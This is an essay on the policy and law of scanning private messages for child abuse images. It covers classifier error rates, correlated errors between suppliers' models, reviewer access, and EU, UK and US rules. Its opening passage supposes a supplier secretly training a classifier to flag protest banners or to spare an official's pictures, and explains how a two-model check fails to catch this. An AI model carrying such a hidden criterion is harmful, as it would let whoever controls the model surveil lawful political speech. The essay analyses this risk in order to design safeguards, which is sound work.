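An operator could also buy classifiers from two suppliers and act only when both flag a picture. Suppose supplier A has secretly trained its model to flag a protest banner, and supplier B's model has no such criterion. Each model catches 90% of illegal pictures and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary innocent ones. The table shows a day on a service with 1,000 illegal pictures and a billion innocent ones, 10,000 of which show the banner. In the last column, B's training data overlap with A's, so B repeats half of A's ordinary mistakes and flags 60%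 of the banner pictures.

| Pictures flagged | A alone | A and B, unrelated mistakes | A and B, shared training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal pictures | 900 | 810 | 810 to 900 |
| Ordinary innocent pictures | 1 million | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Pictures of the banner | 10,000 | 10 | 6,000 |

If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the second model removes nearly all the banner flags. But a picture of the banner is still 1,000 times as likely to be flagged as any other innocent picture, because model A always flags it and only model B can prevent a false flag. If model B tends to wrongly flag crowds at night, people who photograph evening protests lose much of that protection. The rule also gives each supplier a veto, so supplier A could train its model not to flag a favoured official's pictures, and supplier B could not override it.

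The second supplier offers much less protection if both companies trained on the same data, even if B is honest. If both bought the same labelled pictures, and someone had labelled the protest photographs "illegal", both models could learn to flag the banner. Hartmann and colleagues mention a hate-speech dataset in which one author wrote 90% of the racist tweets. Two companies that trained on it could both produce models that treat that author's habits as signs of racism. The commercial filters that Hartmann and colleagues audited also wrongly flagged slurs reclaimed by minorities and replies that challenged hate speech, so requiring two such filters to agree would not reliably protect those messages.

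Research suggests that language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

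Adding more models may not help. In the 2026 benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Raising the threshold may not help either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found in a small test that models from different companies were confident in the mistakes they shared.

These tests used questions with several wrong answers. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so two classifiers that are both wrong about a picture always agree. For a scanner, the important figure is how often B is wrong about the pictures that A gets wrong.

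A regulator could look for suppliers whose models fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a compression program to measure how much structure the writing of 38 models shared. The least similar pairs had about half as much shared failure beyond chance as the most similar pairs. Comparing only the meaning of the models' answers did not distinguish pairs with more shared failure from pairs with less. Even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than chance would predict, so the regulator should still test both classifiers on the same pictures.

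### What a flag can lead to

The harm from a classifier's mistakes depends on who learns of them. Suppose an app has a million users who each take 1,000 innocent photographs a year, and its classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the photographs. That is a million false flags a year. If the mistakes fall at random, about 632,000 users will have at least one photograph wrongly flagged.

| Rule | What the million false flags lead to |
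|---|---|
| Police receive every flagged picture | Police see innocent pictures from about 632,000 people |
| Only the user receives a warning | Users see a million needless warnings, and nobody else learns of them |
| The system reveals nothing until an account has ten flags | Police probably see nobody's pictures |
| Company staff check a small copy first | Staff see a million innocent pictures, and police see 10,000 if staff wrongly pass on 1% |
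| Police need a court order to open a picture | Police see only what judges approve, but may hold a list of 632,000 flagged people |

The ten-flag rule works well against random mistakes but poorly against systematic ones. If the classifier flags 1% of the photographs taken by nurses who document wounds, those with 1,000 photographs will average ten flags each, and more than half of them will reach the limit. Anyone with ten pictures of a banner that the classifier always flags will also reach it.

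If a classifier flagged a photo of a protest banner, a human reviewer could recognise the banner and reject the flag. Apple relied on this argument when it defended its photo scanner. 9to5Mac quotes the company as saying that an innocent picture on the hash list would have no effect unless someone also told Apple's reviewers to flag it and coerced them into doing so. This protects people only if the reviewers can resist a government that has already corrupted the list. Review also lets strangers see private photos. Giving reviewers a low-resolution copy can hide a document in the background, but they can still see that the photo shows a child in the bath.

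In 2021 Apple published a security review of two tools whose mistakes had very different consequences. The photo scanner could lead to a closed account and a report to a child-protection body. The other tool, a classifier in the Messages app, warned children about sexually explicit pictures. If it wrongly flagged a picture for a 15-year-old, the child saw an unnecessary warning and could still open the picture. For children under 13, parents could choose to be notified, but only if the child went ahead after two warnings. The notification did not include the picture, but the child's phone kept it so that parents could check. Apple also considered an abusive partner who secretly registered an adult's account as a child's. The victim would still see both warnings and could stop before the phone notified anyone.

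Scheffler and Mayer suggest matching the response to the method of detection. Machine learning may identify content less reliably than a list does, so it may call for a weaker response or more transparency. An operator could let a classifier warn the user but allow only matches with a certified list to trigger a report.

### Keeping the limits in place

A company can change what happens after a flag, as OpenAI did with its police referrals. An app that only warns its user could start reporting to the police after one update. Apple said it might change its match threshold after measuring more errors, though it would keep to its one-in-a-trillion limit.

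Some limits are harder to change than others. Apple could not have lowered its match threshold by changing only its servers, because the phones created the key shares that Apple needed. Lowering it would have required new phone software, which researchers could inspect. But Apple could have skipped the staff review without changing anything on the phones. A phone could enforce a requirement for a court order by encrypting a flagged picture so that opening it required one key from the company and another from the court.

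Levy and Robinson propose tying each query to a published fingerprint of the hash list, so that the query fails if anyone has changed the list. An operator could tie queries to the threshold and the permitted recipient of flags in the same way. However, the app's developer can remove these checks in the next version. A public log would reveal that version, but only a law could forbid it.

### What a narrow function misses

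Defenders of prediction object that a list contains only material that somebody has already found. If an abuser photographs a child tonight, the picture will not be on any list tomorrow, and that child may be in more immediate danger than children in pictures that have circulated for years. A new grooming conversation has no earlier copy to match.

Suppose 300 of the day's 1,000 illegal pictures are new. Hash matching cannot find any of them except by accident. A classifier that catches 90% would find 270, but its million false flags come to about 3,700 for each new illegal picture it finds. Requiring a second, independent model to agree would cut the false flags to about 1,000 and still find 243 of the new pictures. This is a strong argument for prediction, but it depends on the suppliers' models making unrelated mistakes.

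Warnings can recover some of the lost coverage without reporting anyone. A child who receives a grooming message can block the sender or show the warning to a parent. But two abusers who exchange new pictures will both ignore the warning. Stopping them requires someone outside the conversation to learn of the flag. Under a rule that requires ten flags before anyone is told, no one would learn of a man who sends three new pictures of his daughter.

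## What the law fixes and what it leaves to the classifier

The law determines whether anyone outside a conversation may learn of a flag. A law on scanning can also specify the purpose, the technology, a maximum error rate or the criterion itself. The table shows how far European, British and American rules specify these.

| Rules | Purpose | Technology | Error rate | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
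| EU interim regulation | Detecting child sexual abuse | Any that is up to date and as unintrusive as possible | As low as possible, with no figure | Risk factors for grooming, none for new images |
| Proposed EU regulation | The same | Under negotiation | Under negotiation | "Indicators" from a new EU agency |
| UK Online Safety Act | Detecting child abuse content, and terrorism content posted publicly | Must be accredited | Minimum standards set by a minister | None beyond the legal definitions |
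| US Supreme Court rulings on drug dogs | Not limited to one offence | Any | No figure | Must reveal only contraband |

### The EU's interim rules

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages, but a temporary exemption introduced in 2021 let companies scan them voluntarily for child sexual abuse. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so. The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026, a week after Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). In July the EU adopted a replacement, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, which applies until 3 April 2028.

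The *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, allows companies to scan only to detect, report and remove child sexual abuse material and to detect and report grooming. EU criminal law defines both. Companies may keep flagged data for at most 12 months and only for listed uses, such as reporting a suspect or handling an appeal. They may answer police requests only about child sexual abuse offences, so they may not keep a flagged picture in case the police want it for a drugs case.

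The regulation sets no maximum error rate. The technology must limit errors "to the maximum extent possible", so a company with a poor classifier could argue that nobody has built a better one. Companies must publish the "numbers and ratios" of their false positives every year, but the regulation does not define the ratio. A company using the photo classifier from the earlier example, which wrongly flagged one innocent picture in 1,000, could report an error rate of 0.1% (the share of innocent pictures flagged) or 99.9% (the share of flags that were wrong). The European Commission, which designs the reporting form, could prevent companies from choosing between these figures by asking for both.

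The regulation comes closest to setting a criterion in its rule on grooming, which lets detectors use only "relevant key indicators" and objective risk factors, such as a difference in age and the likely involvement of a child. An inspector could check a rule that compared the ages on two accounts. But many users give a false age or none, so a detector may have to use another trained classifier to guess ages from the way people write.

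Software that scans text must also be unable to "deduce the substance" of messages, and able only to detect patterns that suggest abuse. A program that searches for listed phrases fits this rule. The rule is hard to apply to a language model, which processes the whole conversation but may output only "yes" or "no". Such a model could comply if the rule concerns what the company learns, because its output is narrow. It probably could not comply if the rule concerns what the model infers internally, and a less capable detector that made more mistakes might then be the lawful choice.

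A company must assess the privacy risks of each "specific technology" and consult the data protection authority before using it. The regulation does not settle whether a retrained classifier counts as a different technology. General EU data protection law requires a company to review its assessment when the risk changes, but the company judges first whether the risk has changed. If it retrained a classifier on new labels and found no extra risk, the authority might not hear of the change until the next annual report, which need not describe the labels.

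The regulation also leaves a gap in how it protects people who are wrongly flagged. A human must confirm a new image or a suspected grooming conversation before the company reports it, though the regulation does not require this for matches with known images. If the company removes content or blocks an account, it must tell the user how to complain. But if a reviewer opens a family's bath-time picture and finds it innocent, the regulation does not require the company to tell the family.

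None of this applies to messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" matter because client-side scanning checks a message before the phone encrypts it. bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* reports that the exclusion rules out client-side scanning, which the previous exemption allowed.

### Known images, new images and grooming

The EU has been negotiating a permanent law since May 2022. The Commission originally proposed letting authorities order a service to scan its users' messages, even encrypted ones. An order could last up to 24 months for abuse images and 12 months for grooming, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*. A new agency, the EU Centre, would supply databases of indicators for known images, new images and grooming.

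For known images, the indicators can be hashes, but for new images and grooming they would in practice be a trained classifier or the examples to train one. "Indicator" therefore covers both a list that an auditor can check entry by entry and a model that nobody can interpret.

The institutions also disagree about who may decide that material is illegal and belongs in the databases. The Council of the EU's *Rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (June 2026) records that Parliament wanted the responsible authorities to be functionally independent. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, refused because some countries may give the job to the police. A police force could then help decide what the scanners look for and also receive the resulting flags.

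Orders to scan everybody on a service are no longer part of the talks. The remaining dispute is over whether companies may keep scanning everybody voluntarily, and what they may scan for. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that Parliament's negotiators want searches to target individual users, with a judge's approval, and to cover only known material. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, argues that the courts would strike down any law that allowed mass surveillance.

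Most governments want to allow searches for more than known images. At least nine countries would let companies search for known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November cited in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). France and Hungary called grooming a red line. Several other countries wanted known and new images, and some wanted only known ones. In a statement to the Council of the EU, Italy had formally objected to mass scanning for new material and grooming.

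Parliament's two main demands are to restrict the search to known material, which narrows the criterion, and to require a judge to name the targets, which reduces the number of people searched. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one innocent picture in 1,000, and judges approve searches of 500 suspects with 1,000 innocent pictures each. The classifier would produce about 500 false flags, compared with a million a day in the earlier example of a service that scans everyone. But it would still flag a suspect's picture of a protest banner if it had learned to flag such pictures.

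On 27 November the Irish presidency of the Council offered a deal that would make voluntary scanning permanent and also let authorities order searches for known and new material, according to HeadTopics' *Chat scanning*. These orders would cover individual users or "specific parts of a service". A "part" could be very broad, since all the group chats on a messaging app might count as one. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital-rights group, called the offer ridiculous. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, quotes his objection that adopting both is not a compromise if the choice is between mass surveillance and targeted measures.

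Accounts differ on how the permanent law would treat encryption. Press reports describe encrypted content as provisionally out of scope, but the June note by the Council of the EU lists encrypted services as within scope. The note adds that companies would not have to decrypt messages or create access to them. A service such as Signal might then have to assess the risk of abuse on its platform without having to scan for it. The presidency's latest offer would also remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages in the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter reports that the German Bar Association warns this could permit client-side scanning.

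Ambassadors discussed the offer on 2 December, and the last planned negotiating session is on 8 December 2026. If that session fails, the interim rules stay in force until April 2028.

### The experts' letter and the replies

Before the ambassadors met, researchers published an open letter against the presidency's plans. The letter had 629 signatories when Cybernews published *Your private chats, scanned?*. According to TechRadar's *Chat Control*, the researchers argue that nobody can currently build a detector for new images or grooming with an error rate below a few percent. They also consider the perceptual hashes used for known images less accurate and easier to manipulate than their makers claimed. They want scanning limited to suspects identified by a judicial authority, and never applied to a whole service or region.

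According to La Notizia's *Chat Control, oltre 400 esperti scrivono all'Ue*, the letter's signatories also warn about scope drift, because a less democratic government could use the same system to find memes critical of it as people share them. Improving the classifier's accuracy would not answer this objection, because a more accurate classifier would find the memes more reliably.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection had already rejected similar arguments in its *EU academic letter response*, a reply to an earlier letter by scientists. It pointed out that critics had predicted a flood of false positives from PhotoDNA and that the flood "has never materialized". It also asked, fairly, how the scientists could predict millions of errors a day if, as they complained, nobody had openly evaluated the technology. But PhotoDNA's record concerns copies of known images, so it is weak evidence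 about grooming detectors. A flood of false positives could also go unnoticed, since people seldom learn that a reviewer has opened their pictures.

Their strongest argument is that a judge cannot name someone whom nobody yet suspects, and a flag is sometimes the first sign of abuse. In April 2026, as the old exemption was about to lapse, 247 organisations called detection at scale "indispensable" in Eurochild's *This is sadly no April Fool's joke*. Hannah Swirsky of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, told TechRadar in July that the scale of the problem made it a mistake to search only individual suspects. The Council, which represents EU governments, made the same case when it backed the return of voluntary scanning. It argued that companies' reports help to rescue victims and convict offenders, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees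 to reinstate temporary rules for detecting child abuse online*.

This argument supports scanning everybody for known images more strongly than scanning everybody for grooming. Both can reveal an unknown suspect, but scanning against a certified hash list exposes far fewer innocent people for each suspect found. A law could reasonably allow scanning for known images and require a judge's approval to scan for grooming, though this would miss abusers who only groom children and never share a known image.

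### Britain's accredited technology

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom order a service to use "accredited technology" to find child abuse content, including in private messages. Ofcom must first obtain a report from a skilled person and consider whether the order is necessary and proportionate. An order can last up to three years. Technology qualifies for accreditation if it meets minimum accuracy standards, which a government minister approves after advice from Ofcom.

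An accuracy standard could limit the criterion, depending on how testers measure accuracy. In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that the technology would have to be accurate in detecting only child abuse content, which, read strictly, requires a narrow criterion. But a classifier that flagged every picture of a protest banner could still pass a test on a mixed set of pictures, because such pictures are rare. Ofcom's consultation of December 2024 proposed auditing each technology against a set of principles, possibly with independent performance tests as well. Tests that set a separate limit on false flags for each kind of lawful picture would come much closer to what the minister described.

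Accreditation, like the EU's prior consultation, applies to a "technology", and the Act has no rule on retrained versions. Ofcom could solve this by accrediting a specific set of weights with a specific threshold.

In 2023, while Parliament was debating Ofcom's power to order scanning, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said the company would leave Britain rather than weaken the privacy of its messages. The government replied that Ofcom would order scanning only where it was technically feasible, but left the power in the Act.

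In December 2025 the government added a different aim, to make it impossible for children in Britain to take, share or view nude images on their phones. A classifier on the device would block the picture before a groomer or blackmailer could obtain it. "Nudity" is much broader than "illegal images", so a classifier that flagged a bath-time picture would be working as declared. The classifier could more easily stay within its declared scope, but only because the law would cover more pictures. The harm is small if the phone blocks the picture without reporting it. If a later law required phones to report what they blocked, the same classifier would cause many lawful pictures to be reported.

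### Contraband and American dogs

American federal law requires companies to report abuse images they know about but does not require them to search for them. Whether the government could require such searches depends largely on the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, and on a line of cases about drugs.

In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel and found white powder, and a federal agent tested a trace of it for cocaine. The Supreme Court held that the test was not a search because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing cocaine. *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) applied the same reasoning to a drug-detection dog that sniffed a car during a traffic stop. The Court distinguished the dog from a thermal imager pointed at a house because the imager could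 reveal lawful activity inside.

These rulings depend on a narrow criterion as well as a narrow output. A thermal imager that gave only one bit, such as whether someone is taking a bath, would still reveal something lawful. Justice David Souter, dissenting in *Caballes*, thought the majority had wrongly assumed that drug dogs are infallible. He cited a study in which dogs gave false alerts in 12.5% to 60% of tests, depending on the length of the search. The majority replied that nobody had suggested a false alert would by itself reveal any legitimate private information.

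*Florida v. Harris* (2013) concerned the reliability of a drug-detection dog, Aldo, who had twice alerted to the same man's truck. Neither search found any of the drugs he was trained to detect. Florida's highest court had demanded records of how often Aldo was wrong in the field, but the US Supreme Court unanimously held that such records are not always required. If a dog has passed a test in a controlled setting, a court may presume that its alert justifies a search, though the defendant can challenge the test or the dog's record. The Court preferred controlled tests because a dog that seems wrong in the field may have correctly detected the odor of drugs that are no longer there.

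Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company has voluntarily flagged by hash matching. The Fifth Circuit, in *United States v. Reddick* (2018), and the Sixth, in *United States v. Miller* (2020), allowed police to open the file without one because the match had already made its contents almost certain. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), where Google had reported four images that none of its staff had opened, and the agent learned much more by looking at them than the match had shown. The Second Circuit took a similar view in *United States v. Maher* (2024), but let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

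Even the rulings that favoured the police depend on a match with a particular file that somebody had already examined. A classifier's flag on a new picture means only that the picture resembles the training examples. In the earlier example, only one flag in 1,100 was correct, so a flag would fall far short of the "fair probability" that American courts require before a search.

### When the dog is retrained

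The reasoning in *Jacobsen* could extend to a scanner that compares files with a certified list of illegal images, because possessing those images is a crime. It applies less well to a classifier that predicts whether a new picture is illegal, because someone has to test whether the classifier reveals only contraband. If the classifier also flags protest banners, a flag can reveal a lawful political act, and the scanner is then more like the thermal imager than the dog.

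The reasoning does not work at all for grooming. People can lawfully write "Don't tell your mum", unlike possessing cocaine, so a detector that responds to those words cannot reveal only contraband. A court could still allow such a detector with a warrant or under some other exception, but not on the ground that it reveals nothing lawful.

*Harris* is harder to apply to a classifier that keeps changing than to a drug dog. A classifier certified in March and retrained in May may flag different pictures under the same name, so a court that relied on the March certificate would be trusting a version that nobody had tested. Controlled tests may also be less informative for classifiers. A trainer can test a dog by hiding real cocaine in a real car, but the chats used to test a grooming detector may look little like a real family's messages.

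Defence experts can test a classifier more thoroughly than a dog. They can run thousands of lawful pictures through the exact version that flagged their client, while Aldo, the dog in *Harris*, could be tested only a few times before he got tired. But the chance *Harris* gives defendants to challenge a dog's reliability is of little use against a classifier if the operator has kept no copy of the old version or refuses to hand it over.

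The law may also treat running a program on a person's phone differently from having a dog sniff the outside of their car. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the Supreme Court held that taking a drug dog onto a homeowner's porch was a search, because the police had no permission to be there for that purpose. A person whose phone had to run a government scanner could argue that this intrudes even further, like taking the dog inside the house.

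### What a statute could require

A statute could require operators to publish a scope specification with a separate error limit for each kind of lawful picture. Lawmakers should set those limits themselves, because deciding how many family photographs strangers may open is a political question. They should also define the error rate, so that operators cannot choose whichever ratio looks better. Courts could enforce the specification by refusing evidence that falls outside it. If a scanner for abuse images flagged a photograph of cannabis plants, prosecutors could not use the photograph, even though the plants were real. Judges may dislike excluding proof of a serious crime, but the rule would give the police less to gain from a broad classifier.

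The approval should name one version, including its weights, threshold, hash list and any written policy. This would close the gap left by approving a "technology", but approval would be slow if regulators treated every update as new. Under EU data protection law, an authority has up to eight weeks to answer a prior consultation and can take six more, so a classifier updated every month could change again before the previous version was approved. The operator and regulator would therefore need to agree in advance on a plan for routine updates. The operator should also have to keep every version for as long as anyone could still face trial because of its flags.

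The operator should notify everyone whose picture or message a reviewer opened and found innocent, even if it took no action against them. Negotiators on the permanent EU law have provisionally agreed to a six-month ban on telling users about reports, according to the Council of the EU. Secrecy protects an investigation while a report is open, but it is much less justified once a reviewer has cleared the picture. Some people would find the notice distressing. A service that wrongly flagged a million pictures a day would also have to send up to a million notices daily, and its users would soon know its error rate.

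The law could also set an expiry date for permission to scan. When permission lapsed in April 2026, companies had no legal basis for scanning for more than three months, and child-protection groups called the consequences devastating. The delay also led to a stronger exclusion for encrypted messages in the rules that returned in July. A permanent exemption, as the Irish presidency proposes, would remove the pressure of a deadline. The Commission's original proposal suggests a less abrupt arrangement, in which orders would have ended after 12 months for grooming and 24 months for images. A statute could similarly give certified hash lists a long permission and trained classifiers a short one, renewed only if new tests showed that the current version met its limits.
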